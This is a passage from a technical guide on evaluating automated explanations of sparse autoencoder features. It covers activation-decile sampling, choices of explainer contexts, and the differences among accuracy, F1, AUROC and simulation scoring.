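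The autoencoder may cause some of the errors on harder negatives. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words beginning with S might be active on 95 percent of them but not on an arbitrary 5 percent, because a more specific feature activates on those instead. The two features may well have similar directions, in which case this method would select the missing 5 percent as negatives. A scorer given the explanation "words beginning with S" would label them as activating and be marked wrong, although no short explanation could list the exceptions.

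## From which part of the activation range should the activating contexts come?

A feature's activation might be 0.2 in one context and 10 in another, and a detection test counts both contexts as positives. The researcher has to decide how many weak and strong activations to include. This choice affects the score because scorers tend to make more mistakes on weak activations. EleutherAI saw this in 2024 when it plotted detection results for GPT-2 features by activation strength. EleutherAI suggested that weak activations are less related to what a feature represents, especially in autoencoders with fewer features.

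### Four ways to draw the contexts

The simplest method is to take the contexts with the strongest activations, which usually show the clearest pattern. According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers who compute simulation scores normally mix the strongest contexts with randomly chosen activating ones. This biases the score towards strong activations but makes it steadier when there are few contexts, which helps because simulation takes a lot of compute.

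A uniform random draw gives every activating context the same chance of being selected. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of N2G, an automated method that describes a feature using up to 16 random contexts that activate it.

SAEBench's importance-weighted draw favours strong activations but can still include weak ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows the SAEBench procedure, drops any feature with no activations left for this draw after the strongest are set aside.

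Quantile sampling divides the activating contexts into equal-sized groups by activation strength and draws the same number from each. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. use ten groups, called deciles.

To see how much these methods differ, suppose a feature has 1,000 activating contexts, with activations between 0 and 10. Half of the contexts peak between 0 and 1, a quarter between 1 and 2, an eighth between 2 and 3, and so on. A test needs 100 of these contexts.

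| Method | Share from the weaker half | Share from the strongest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest contexts | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform random draw | About 50% | About 10% |
| Draw weighted by activation | About 17% | About 32% |
| Ten from each decile | 50% | 10% |

The uniform draw and the decile draw produce the same mix on average, but the decile draw guarantees that mix in every test, which matters most when the test is small. If a researcher draws ten contexts uniformly at random, there is a 35 percent chance that none comes from the strongest tenth.

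### Decile sampling step by step

Let z(t) again be the feature's activation on the token at position t. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each activating context c, find its highest activation, m(c) = max z(t) over all positions t in c.
2. Sort the contexts by m(c).
3. Cut the sorted list into ten groups with equal numbers of contexts.
4. Draw ten contexts at random from each group, for a total of 100.

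Paulo and colleagues say that they sorted contexts by highest activation in a related experiment with five groups. They don't say this about their detection test, but it presumably works the same way. Under this rule, a context with one strongly active token ranks as high as a context with several.

Deciles contain equal numbers of contexts, but they can cover very unequal ranges of activation. For the invented feature, the weakest decile runs from 0 to 0.2 and the strongest from 3.4 to 10. Half of the deciles lie below 1, so half of the positives in the test have activations in the lowest tenth of the range.

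The alternative is to divide the activation range into intervals of equal width. EleutherAI's 2024 post includes plots that sort 1,000 contexts into twenty activation intervals, presumably of equal width, following earlier plots by Bricken and colleagues. Such plots show how a feature behaves at a given strength, even if that strength is rare. Equal-width intervals are less practical for choosing test contexts. With ten intervals, the lowest would contain 500 of the invented feature's contexts and the highest about two. Only the lowest six would each contain the ten contexts that the test needs.

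Boggust and colleagues use deciles for detection, but for some other measures they follow an evaluation framework called FADE, which samples strong activations more heavily. They take 20 percent of the positives from the very top and the rest from four groups: the weakest half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the strongest twentieth. If each group supplies the same number, only 20 percent of the positives come from the weakest half and about 40 percent from the strongest twentieth.

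### What the explainer sees and what the test contains

Paulo and colleagues varied the sampling of the explainer's contexts but not of the test contexts. For more than 500 features, they compared explanations written from the most strongly activating contexts, from random ones, and from a fixed number in each quantile. They tested all the explanations on their usual mix of contexts, with positives from every decile. The table gives the median scores, with the range of the middle half of features in brackets for detection.

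| Contexts shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| From each quantile | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and quantile sampling gave almost the same results. This is unsurprising, because a random draw of 40 contexts per explanation nearly always includes some from every part of the range. Sampling from the whole range scored only 0.02 higher on detection than using the strongest contexts, which is small compared with the differences between features. On embedding scoring, which compares meanings, using the strongest contexts did best.

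The difference in detection is small because two effects partly cancel. With explanations written from the strongest contexts, the scorer correctly rejected more negatives but accepted fewer positives, particularly from the weaker deciles. Its accuracy also fell on weaker deciles with the other explanations, but by less. Paulo and colleagues describe the explanations from the strongest contexts as more concise and specific, and those from the whole range as sometimes too broad.

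EleutherAI had found a similar pattern in 2024. It tried giving the explainer the 10, 20 or 40 strongest contexts, samples from the strongest 200, samples from the whole range, and a mixture. For GPT-2, explanations based only on the strongest contexts scored worse than those based on the whole range. EleutherAI thought this made sense because an explanation should score higher when the explainer's contexts resemble the test contexts. The advantage of whole-range explanations may therefore depend on testing them across the whole range.

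The choice of test contexts could reverse the result. Suppose the scorer accepts 90 percent of positives in the strongest decile with either explanation. With each weaker decile, this share falls by 6 percentage points for the explanation from the strongest contexts and by 2 points for the whole-range explanation.

| | Explanation from strongest contexts | Explanation from whole range |
|---|---|---|
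| Positives accepted in the strongest decile | 90% | 90% |
| Positives accepted in the weakest decile | 36% | 72% |
| Positives accepted on average | 63% | 81% |
| Negatives rejected | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy with positives from all deciles | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy with positives from the strongest decile only | 0.925 | 0.875 |

A researcher who tested only strong activations would prefer the explanation that misses nearly two-thirds of the weakest positives. Paulo and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for hiding failures on weaker activations, because researchers wrote explanations from the strongest contexts and then tested them on a small part of the activation range.

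Explanations written from the strongest contexts are still common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of why explanation scores vary, gives the explainer the ten sentences with the highest activations. Boggust and colleagues use the strongest 5, 10 or 20 contexts, depending on the method, though they draw the test positives evenly from ten quantiles. With the strongest 20, an explainer prompt based on EleutherAI's reached an average detection score of 0.86 on GPT-2 features, so explanations written this way can do well on weaker activations too. The 0.86 isn't directly comparable with the 0.72 above, because the features, the models and the method of extracting contexts all differed.

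For rare features, it also matters whether a researcher divides the contexts into deciles before or after removing the ones given to the explainer. Suppose a feature has 200 activating contexts and the explainer receives the strongest 40, which make up the top two deciles. If the researcher then divides the other 160 into ten new "deciles", the test will contain none of the feature's strongest activations, even though it includes ten positives from each group.

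### Two features with opposite results

Paulo and colleagues give two examples from their autoencoder with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. The explainer did better with contexts from the whole range in one example and with only the strongest contexts in the other.

The first feature responds to buffers. Given the strongest contexts, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, in settings such as chemistry or data processing. This explanation had a detection score of 0.74. The score was 0.93 for the explanation written from contexts across the whole activation range, which described words for separation in space or time, and also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television show.

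The strongest contexts gave the explainer no reason to mention Buffy. Its description of a buffer was accurate but covered only part of what activates the feature. If the test had the usual 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the scorer rejected every negative, a score of 0.74 means the scorer accepted only 48 positives. With the whole-range explanation, it must have accepted at least 86.

The second feature responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and to people eating, serving or storing it. The explainer identified this pattern from the strongest contexts, and its explanation scored 0.89. When it was given contexts from the whole range, it described tokens next to prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That explanation fits almost any English text and scored 0.54, barely above chance.

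The score of 0.89 suggests that many of the food feature's weak activations fit the food explanation and were not just noise that distracted the explainer. If the test was the usual one, the scorer accepted at least 78 of the 100 positives using that explanation. Only 50 positives came from the stronger half of the range, so at least 28 of those accepted came from the weaker half. The explainer had failed to find the pattern in the more varied set.

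The two examples show what can go wrong with each method, but not how often it happens. A researcher with enough resources could write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one with the higher score. The chosen explanation would then need to be tested on new contexts, because picking the higher of two scores favours an explanation whose score was raised by chance.

### Should weak activations count?

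There are good reasons to give weak activations less weight. For example, the Arabic-script feature's weak activations mostly fall on text that isn't Arabic. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the proposed explanation, using about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations consistently received high ratings.

Weak activations also contribute less to the autoencoder's output. An activation of 0.2 adds one-fiftieth as much as an activation of 10. A reader of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post about Templeton and colleagues' work, commented that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but still does some harm. The reader suggested measuring what share of a feature's total activation falls on the concept, instead of counting how often the feature is active there.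 A detection test could approximate this by drawing positives with probability proportional to activation. For the invented feature with 1,000 contexts, this would reduce the weaker half's share of the positives from 50 to 17 percent.

Weak activations can be meaningful. The strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, nearby tourist attractions and other monuments. The explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strong activations well, but it would often be wrong if applied whenever the feature is active. This objection appears in the blog post under the heading "A Feature Isn't Its Highest Activating Examples".

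Sometimes weakly and strongly activating contexts share the same concept and differ only in wording. Boggust and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature that activates on days of the week in full sentences. When they gave people a short description that mentioned only days of the week, many wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature slightly. When the description also mentioned specific events, people wrote longer phrases, which activated it more strongly.

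A low detection score on weakly activating contexts doesn't show whether weak activations are noise, because the explanation might be inaccurate. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with an odd-one-out test that uses no explanation. The judge, a person or a language model, sees five contexts of 32 tokens and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it, all within the same activation decile. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

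They ran the test on autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher in the strongest decile than in the weakest, but it stayed well above chance even in the weakest. People averaged 65 percent over 56 features, and 78 percent on the strongest deciles. For the features that were easiest to interpret overall, accuracy stayed above 75 percent even in the weakest deciles. That last result is partly due to selection, since this group only includes features with a high average over all deciles. The result for features in general doesn't depend on this selection.

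This is good evidence that weak activations are not just noise, at least in this small model, but it doesn't show that a scorer could recognise them in a detection test. Paulo and Belrose marked the active tokens in the four activating contexts and random tokens in the fifth, so the judge could look for marks that didn't follow a pattern. A detection scorer can't do this because its contexts are unmarked. The four contexts also came from the same decile, so they could have something in common that the feature's strong activations lack.

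A second version of the test addresses this last possibility by using five contexts that all activate the feature, with one from a different decile than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found a context from the weakest decile among four from the strongest decile 51 percent of the time, so weakly activating contexts often look different from strongly activating ones. When one strong context appeared among four weak ones, the model found it only about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Perhaps the strong context looked like the most typical example, and one of the weak ones seemed out of place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be simple on-off detectors of a single concept, because contexts from different deciles would then look alike.

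What counts as a weak activation also depends on the autoencoder. Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest activations, while a JumpReLU autoencoder sets activations to zero if they fall below a learned threshold, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* explains. These rules remove different weak activations, so the weakest decile of one autoencoder may contain activations that another would have removed.

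### Looking at accuracy by decile

A researcher who draws equal numbers of contexts from each decile can calculate the scorer's accuracy for each decile. Plotting these ten accuracies and the accuracy on negatives shows where an explanation fails. In the invented comparison above, the scorer using the explanation written from the strongest contexts accepted 63 percent of positives overall, but 90 percent in the strongest decile and 36 percent in the weakest.

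A different explanation could have the same average because the scorer accepts 63 percent of the activating contexts in every decile. This might happen if the explanation left out one of the feature's common uses. For example, "stop after don't" would miss "won't stop" at every strength if the feature responded equally strongly to both phrases. The explainer would then need more varied examples of strong activations. If accuracy falls only in the weaker deciles, giving the explainer examples of weaker activations would be more useful, as would stating that the explanation applies only to strong ones.

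An average can also make a feature look more consistent than it is. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the odd-one-out test to a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The study uses six trials for each decile with contexts available, reports the mean accuracy for each feature, and counts the feature as interpretable if the mean is at least 0.5. A feature tested in nine deciles would pass with a mean of 0.56 if the judge had perfect accuracy in four deciles and chance accuracy in the other five.

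The curve for a single feature is imprecise. With ten positives per decile, one changed answer shifts that decile's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points, and if the scorer accepts seven out of ten, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. An average over 500 features uses 5,000 contexts per decile, which is enough to compare explainers or sampling methods. To study one feature's weak activations, a researcher would need many more contexts from the weaker deciles.

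## Should the result be reported as accuracy, F1 or AUROC?

Researchers report detection results as accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 or AUROC. A perfect result is 1 on all four, but a score of 0.80 can mean quite different things depending on the measure.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

Three of the measures come straight from the numbers of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN):

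accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. An explanation with perfect recall and 1 percent precision has an F1 of 0.02, while the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

In the running example, the scorer accepts 68 of 100 positives and 8 of 100 negatives. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 0.80, and F1 is 136 / (136 + 8 + 32), or 0.77.

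True negatives don't appear in the formula for F1. A scorer that correctly rejects another thousand unrelated contexts gets no credit for them, while its accuracy climbs towards 1. F1 still depends on the mix of contexts, though, because more negatives give the scorer more chances to accept one wrongly. If r is the share of positives accepted, f is the share of negatives accepted, and k is the number of negatives per positive, then

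F1 = 2r / (1 + r + k·f).

The table applies this to the narrow explanation from the running example, the broad one (which accepts 92 percent of positives and 32 percent of negatives), and a scorer that accepts everything.

| Positives / negatives | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 50 / 20 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 4 / 10 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
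| 1 / 999 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

With 50 positives and 20 negatives, the explanation "any text at all" gets a higher F1 than the narrow explanation, even though only the narrow one gives the scorer useful information. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, "any text at all" gets an F1 of 0.67, so 0.70 is a poor F1 in a balanced test, although an accuracy of 0.70 is well above chance. Rejecting every context gives an F1 of 0 whatever the mix.

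F1 is also higher for the broad explanation than for the narrow one in the balanced test, even though their accuracy is the same. Random negatives already make broad explanations look better than they are, and F1 adds to that bias when the test has few negatives. The narrow explanation gets the higher F1 only when negatives are more common.

### AUROC needs graded answers

AUROC requires a number for each context that says how strongly the scorer leans towards yes. Someone who turns these numbers into verdicts has to choose a cut-off, and a lower cut-off accepts more contexts of both kinds. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve plots the share of positives accepted against the share of negatives accepted as the cut-off moves. AUROC is the area under this curve. It can also be calculated by comparing every positive with every negative:

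AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs).

One way to get graded answers is to use token probabilities, as Delisle and Tan do. Their scorer is given an explanation and one excerpt, and they take the log odds of "Yes" over "No", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the answers are equally likely and positive when "Yes" is more likely. They combine the different tokens that can begin each answer, since a model might write "Yes" in more than one form.

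A researcher without access to the probabilities could ask the scorer to rate each context from 0 to 10. This works with any model, but a model that uses only two or three of the ratings will produce many ties. The researcher could instead ask the yes-or-no question ten times, with random sampling switched on, and count the yeses. This takes ten times as many queries, and contexts that get the same answer every time remain tied.

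### With single verdicts, AUROC is balanced accuracy

Some studies calculate AUROC from one yes-or-no verdict per context. Only two scores are then possible, 1 and 0. A random positive scores higher than a random negative with probability r(1 − f), and ties with it with probability rf + (1 − r)(1 − f). Therefore

AUROC = r(1 − f) + ½[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

= ½[r + (1 − f)] = balanced accuracy.

The running example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The positive scores higher in 68 × 92 = 6,256 of them, and 3,488 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 8,000 out of 10,000, or 0.80 again. In a balanced test, accuracy, balanced accuracy and single-verdict AUROC are equal.

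The meaning of a reported AUROC therefore depends on whether the scorer gave graded or binary answers. Paulo and colleagues reserve AUROC for surprisal and embedding scoring, which both give each context a graded score. Delisle and Tan also use graded answers, so their detection scores are true AUROCs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports detection as an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) but describes its detection scores as binary. If its scorer gave one binary verdict per context, as this suggests, the reported figure is balanced accuracy. Comparing it directly with Delisle and Tan's figures would be a mistake, because graded answers usually give a higher AUROC than binary verdicts based on the same answers.

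### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

Suppose a scorer reads the explanation "words about returning or retreating" and gives these probabilities of yes to eight contexts:

| Context | Feature active? | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Troops falling back to a river | Yes | 0.95 |
| A speaker circling back to a topic | Yes | 0.80 |
| A fever that came back overnight | Yes | 0.45 |
| An army that held its ground | No | 0.40 |
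| A refund on a pair of shoes | Yes | 0.30 |
| A meeting moved to Thursday | No | 0.20 |
| Frozen pizzas on sale | No | 0.10 |
| A baritone's first album | No | 0.05 |

There are 16 pairs of a positive and a negative. The positive scores higher in all of them except the refund and the army, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. The verdicts depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Positives accepted | Negatives accepted | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
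|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.42 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A scorer that writes only its more likely answer is using a cut-off of about 0.50, the worst of the three here. A more cautious scorer might give every context half the probability shown. The contexts would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.94, but every probability would be below 0.50. The scorer would reject all eight contexts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.

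Whether to use AUROC depends on what the score is for. A researcher comparing explanations may not care how readily a particular scorer says yes, and AUROC removes much of that tendency's effect on the score. Someone who wants to use the explanation to find activating text needs a yes-or-no decision about each context, and an AUROC of 0.94 doesn't guarantee good decisions. The researcher can move the cut-off, but should choose it on one set of contexts and report results on another, so that chance doesn't inflate the score.

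AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the negatives are. Suppose each negative in the example stood for 100 similar contexts. AUROC would still be 0.94, but at a cut-off of 0.25 the scorer would accept 100 negatives along with the four positives, and precision would fall from 80 percent to 4 percent. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) would fall from 0.95 to 0.76. AUPRC averages the precision at each point where a lower cut-off picks up more positives.

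An AUROC below 0.5 means that negatives outrank positives more often than the reverse. Delisle and Tan found this in a GPT-2 autoencoder trained the standard way, for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage. When Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral judged them, the average was 0.47 against random negatives, which is close to chance, and 0.41 against harder ones. When the models swapped roles, the same features scored above 0.6 against both kinds. A low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the features have no describable pattern.

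### Sanity checks with missing and extra labels

A useful measure should give a correct explanation a higher score than one that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two tests of this requirement and applies them to 18 measures. Both tests start with a neuron and labels marking which inputs contain the concept it responds to, then corrupt the labels and check whether the score goes down.

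The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test keeps the original positive labels and adds new ones to random other inputs, doubling the number of positive labels on average. This imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

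Oikarinen and colleagues put all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and count a neuron as a success if the score falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if it succeeds on more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests, with both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons came from vision and language models and included output neurons, hidden neurons and linear probes, which are directions trained to detect a given concept.

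The simulated neurons are ideal, meaning each is active on exactly the inputs that contain its concept. Oikarinen and colleagues could therefore vary how rare the concept is while keeping everything else fixed. For each level of rarity, they averaged 1,000 runs with 500,000 inputs each. The table shows how far the score fell from a perfect 1.

| Measure | Damage to labels | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
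|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Missing | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Balanced accuracy | Missing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | Missing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F1 | Missing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | Extra | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Balanced accuracy | Extra | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| AUROC | Extra | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| F1 | Extra | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

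Most of these values follow from short formulas. Let γ be the share of inputs that contain the concept. Removing half of the labels turns half of the positives into errors, so accuracy falls by γ/2, which is close to zero when the concept is rare. Balanced accuracy gives the positives half of the total weight no matter how few there are, so it always falls by 0.25.

Doubling the positive labels adds as many false positives as there are positives. These false positives make up only γ/(1 − γ) of the negatives, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. For a concept found in one input in a thousand, half of the positive labels are now wrong, yet balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. F1 does not count true negatives and compares the errors with the true positives, so it falls to two-thirds in both tests, however rare the concept is.

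One row of the table can't be right. The labels here are ones and zeros, so AUROC should equal balanced accuracy, as it does for missing labels. For extra labels, the published falls in AUROC are about 1.5 times as large as the falls in balanced accuracy. A fall of 0.76 is impossible under the formula that Oikarinen and colleagues give, because every positive keeps its label and AUROC therefore can't drop below 0.5. It is still clear that both measures lose nearly all their sensitivity as the concept becomes rare.

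The results on real neurons were similar. The table gives the share of neurons on which each measure fell by more than the threshold, averaged over the vision and language settings.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Passes |

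Recall fails the extra-labels test completely, because extra labels can't lower it, and precision fails the missing-labels test. The measures that pass are F1, AUPRC, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and intersection over union. Intersection over union always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend against relying on any failing measure alone. They treat passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a measure is good.

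They also ran a version of the extra-labels test with meaningful categories, because real explanations that are too broad do not add labels at random. For 1,000 neurons that each recognise one class of image, they replaced the random extra labels with the next broader class in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, and the same measures pass and fail. But balanced accuracy fell on 65 percent of these neurons, compared with none when the extra labels were random, probably because a broader class can contain far more than twice as many images. Balanced accuracy can therefore detect an explanation that is much too broad, even for a rare concept.

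A second experiment suggests that F1's advantage is modest in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function they knew, scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation, and checked whether the correct pairings ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUROC 0.77 and accuracy 0.72. Most of the neurons were output neurons, and the researchers warn that hidden neurons might behave differently. They prefer correlation to cosine similarity because the results for cosine similarity collapsed when they added a constant to every activation. They think that measures using activation strengths did better because reducing activations to yes or no, as a detection test does, loses information.

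### Does the advice apply to detection tests?

The simulations score every input in a large collection, in which positives are as rare as the concept. A typical detection test instead uses a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which removes accuracy's main weakness. If an explanation misses half of what a feature responds to, accuracy in a balanced test falls by 0.25, no matter how rare the feature is.

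Balancing the test doesn't help in the same way with explanations that are too broad, because random negatives rarely include the contexts they wrongly fit. If a feature is active on one context in a thousand, and its explanation fits all of those contexts and an equal number of others, about 90 percent of samples of 100 random negatives will contain none of the wrongly fitted contexts. On those samples, accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and AUROC are all 1.

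F1 passes the extra-labels test because it is calculated from every wrong label. In a detection test, the calculation includes only the few wrong labels in the sample, so the result doesn't apply there. If an explanation fits 5 percent of all negatives, which is about 50 times as many contexts as the feature activates on, accuracy and F1 would still both be about 0.98 in a balanced test, while F1 in ordinary text would be 0.04.

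Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem with correlation, which passes both tests when inputs are sampled uniformly. To imitate the usual practice for simulation scores, they also calculated it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation then fell on only 60 percent of real neurons in the extra-labels test. They explain that oversampling strong activations makes it behave more like recall. Detection tests don't usually take only the strongest activations, but they oversample positives just as heavily.

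They add that a measure can still pass if researchers correct for the way they sampled. For detection, this means giving each negative more weight, because it represents many more contexts than a positive does. In the formula for F1, the researcher would set k to the ratio in ordinary text instead of the ratio in the test. As with precision, this correction needs a more exact value of f than a small test can give. For the explanation that fits twice as many contexts as it should, the true F1 is 0.67, but the corrected estimate is 1.00 if none of the 100 negatives fits the explanation, 0.17 if one does, and lower still if more do.

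Another suggestion is to measure recall on real contexts and precision on texts that a language model writes to fit the explanation, then combine the two into F1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* took this approach. The explanation should fit every generated text, so the researcher doesn't have to search through ordinary text for rare mistakes. But the generated examples may be more typical than those in real text, so this precision can differ from the precision a user would get.

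### What to report

It is more useful to report recall and the false-positive rate separately, along with the numbers of positives and negatives, because any single number combines the two kinds of error. In the running example, the report would give 68 of 100 positives and 8 of 100 random negatives accepted. A reader can then calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1 for this test or for any other mix of positives and negatives. If the test also includes harder negatives, their false-positive rate should be reported separately.

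This section treats the feature's activity as the truth and the explanation as the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some studies do the opposite and treat the feature as a detector of the concept. Reversing the roles swaps precision and recall and changes balanced accuracy, but does not affect accuracy or F1.

An F1 score for many features depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose a scorer is tested on two features, with the same number of contexts for each and half of them positive. It makes no mistakes on the first feature and rejects every context for the second. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.50. Adding up the counts first gives 0.67, because the scorer has accepted half of all the positives and no negatives. Accuracy is 0.75 by either method because the tests are the same size, so only F1 needs a note saying which method the researcher used.

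The minimum reporting checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* covers the text collection, the number of activating examples and how researchers selected them, the number of random draws, the explainer, and a measure of stability. It omits the cut-off and the number and kind of negatives, which a reader needs in order to interpret accuracy or F1. If the scorer gives yes-or-no verdicts, a study only needs to say that it used them unchanged. If the scorer gives graded answers, the study should state the cut-off behind any recall or false-positive rate and which contexts the researchers used to choose it. It should also report AUROC to show how well the scorer ranked the contexts.

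## How does detection differ from predicting the activation of every token?

A detection scorer gives one answer for each context. In simulation scoring, the older method, a language model predicts a separate activation for every token. An explanation can do well on detection and badly on simulation, because a scorer can recognise the kind of text that activates a feature without identifying which tokens activate it.

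### How simulation scoring works

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to test GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. The procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers choose the contexts. OpenAI's published data has ten per neuron, each 64 tokens long. Five are the ones with the strongest activations, and the rest are random.
2. A language model, the simulator, reads the explanation and a context, and predicts the activation of each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
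3. Researchers pool the tokens from all the contexts and calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If a is a token's real activation, g is the predicted one, and ā and ḡ are their averages over all the tokens, then

simulation score = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²].

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Doubling every prediction or adding 3 to all of them leaves the score unchanged, so the predictions do not need to be in the feature's units.

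The simulator can predict activations in two ways. In the token-by-token method, it writes out the predictions. In the all-at-once method, the prompt contains the whole context, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The model computes a probability for every number from 0 to 10 at each of these places, and the researcher takes the average of the numbers, weighted by probability. This method needs only one pass through the text, but it requires the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which Paulo and colleagues say providers of the best closed models do not supply.

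OpenAI mixed contexts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones because neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations. Paulo and colleagues call this mix standard, but they also write that researchers traditionally run simulation only on activating contexts. Both statements can be true if the random contexts come only from activating ones, as their description suggests. OpenAI's random contexts did not have to activate the neuron, so OpenAI could also catch explanations that fit unrelated text.

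Unlike detection answers, predictions for every token can replace a neuron's real activations while the model runs. OpenAI made this replacement and measured how much the model's output changed. An explanation scored 1 if the output didn't change, and 0 if it changed as much as when the neuron's average activation replaced the real values. The test took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

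### The right context but the wrong token

Suppose a feature fires on the word "to" just before a verb of retreat, and its explanation is "words about returning or retreating". The simulator reads a five-token context:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0 |
| were | 0 | 0 |
| forced | 0 | 0 |
| to | 8 | 0 |
| retreat | 0 | 9 |

A detection scorer with this explanation would correctly accept the context. The simulator also matched the context to the explanation, but it predicted the activation on the wrong token, so its correlation is −0.25. If it had predicted 9 for "to" and 0 for "retreat", the correlation would be 1.

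Adding a second five-token context, about frozen pizzas, hardly improves the correlation. If the feature is inactive on that context and the simulator predicts 0 for every token in it, the correlation over all ten tokens is −0.11, while the detection scorer has classified both contexts correctly.

Paulo and colleagues call detection more "forgiving" for this reason. The mistake is harmless if someone wants to find passages about retreat, but it matters if they are studying how the model processes a sentence. A feature that is active on "to" could help the model predict "retreat" as the next word, while one that is active on "retreat" comes too late to do so.

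### Does a yes-or-no answer capture most of the variance?

Paulo and colleagues defend yes-or-no judgements by arguing that a predictor could capture most of the variance in a feature's activations using only two values, zero and the feature's average when active. How much it captures depends on how spread out the active values are.

Let p be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and let its active values have mean m and standard deviation s. The variance over all tokens is

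p·s² + p(1 − p)·m².

A predictor that is right about every token but always outputs m on the active ones leaves only the first term unexplained. It therefore explains this share of the variance:

(1 − p)·m² / [(1 − p)·m² + s²] ≈ m² / (m² + s²) when p is small.

The share is 80 percent if s is half of m and 50 percent if s equals m. Features with many weak activations and a few strong ones can realistically have s equal to m, and the invented feature with 1,000 activating contexts, half of which peak between 0 and 1, is close to this. "Most of the variance" is therefore true of features with fairly even activations but not of all sparse features.

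A larger problem is that the predictor has to be right about each token, whereas a detection scorer judges only the context. Suppose that positives are rare and that k of the n tokens in each positive are active. Someone who knows only which contexts are positives can do no better than predict the same value, k·m/n, for every token in them. This explains

(k / n) × m² / (m² + s²)

of the variance. The table shows the result for contexts of 32 tokens.

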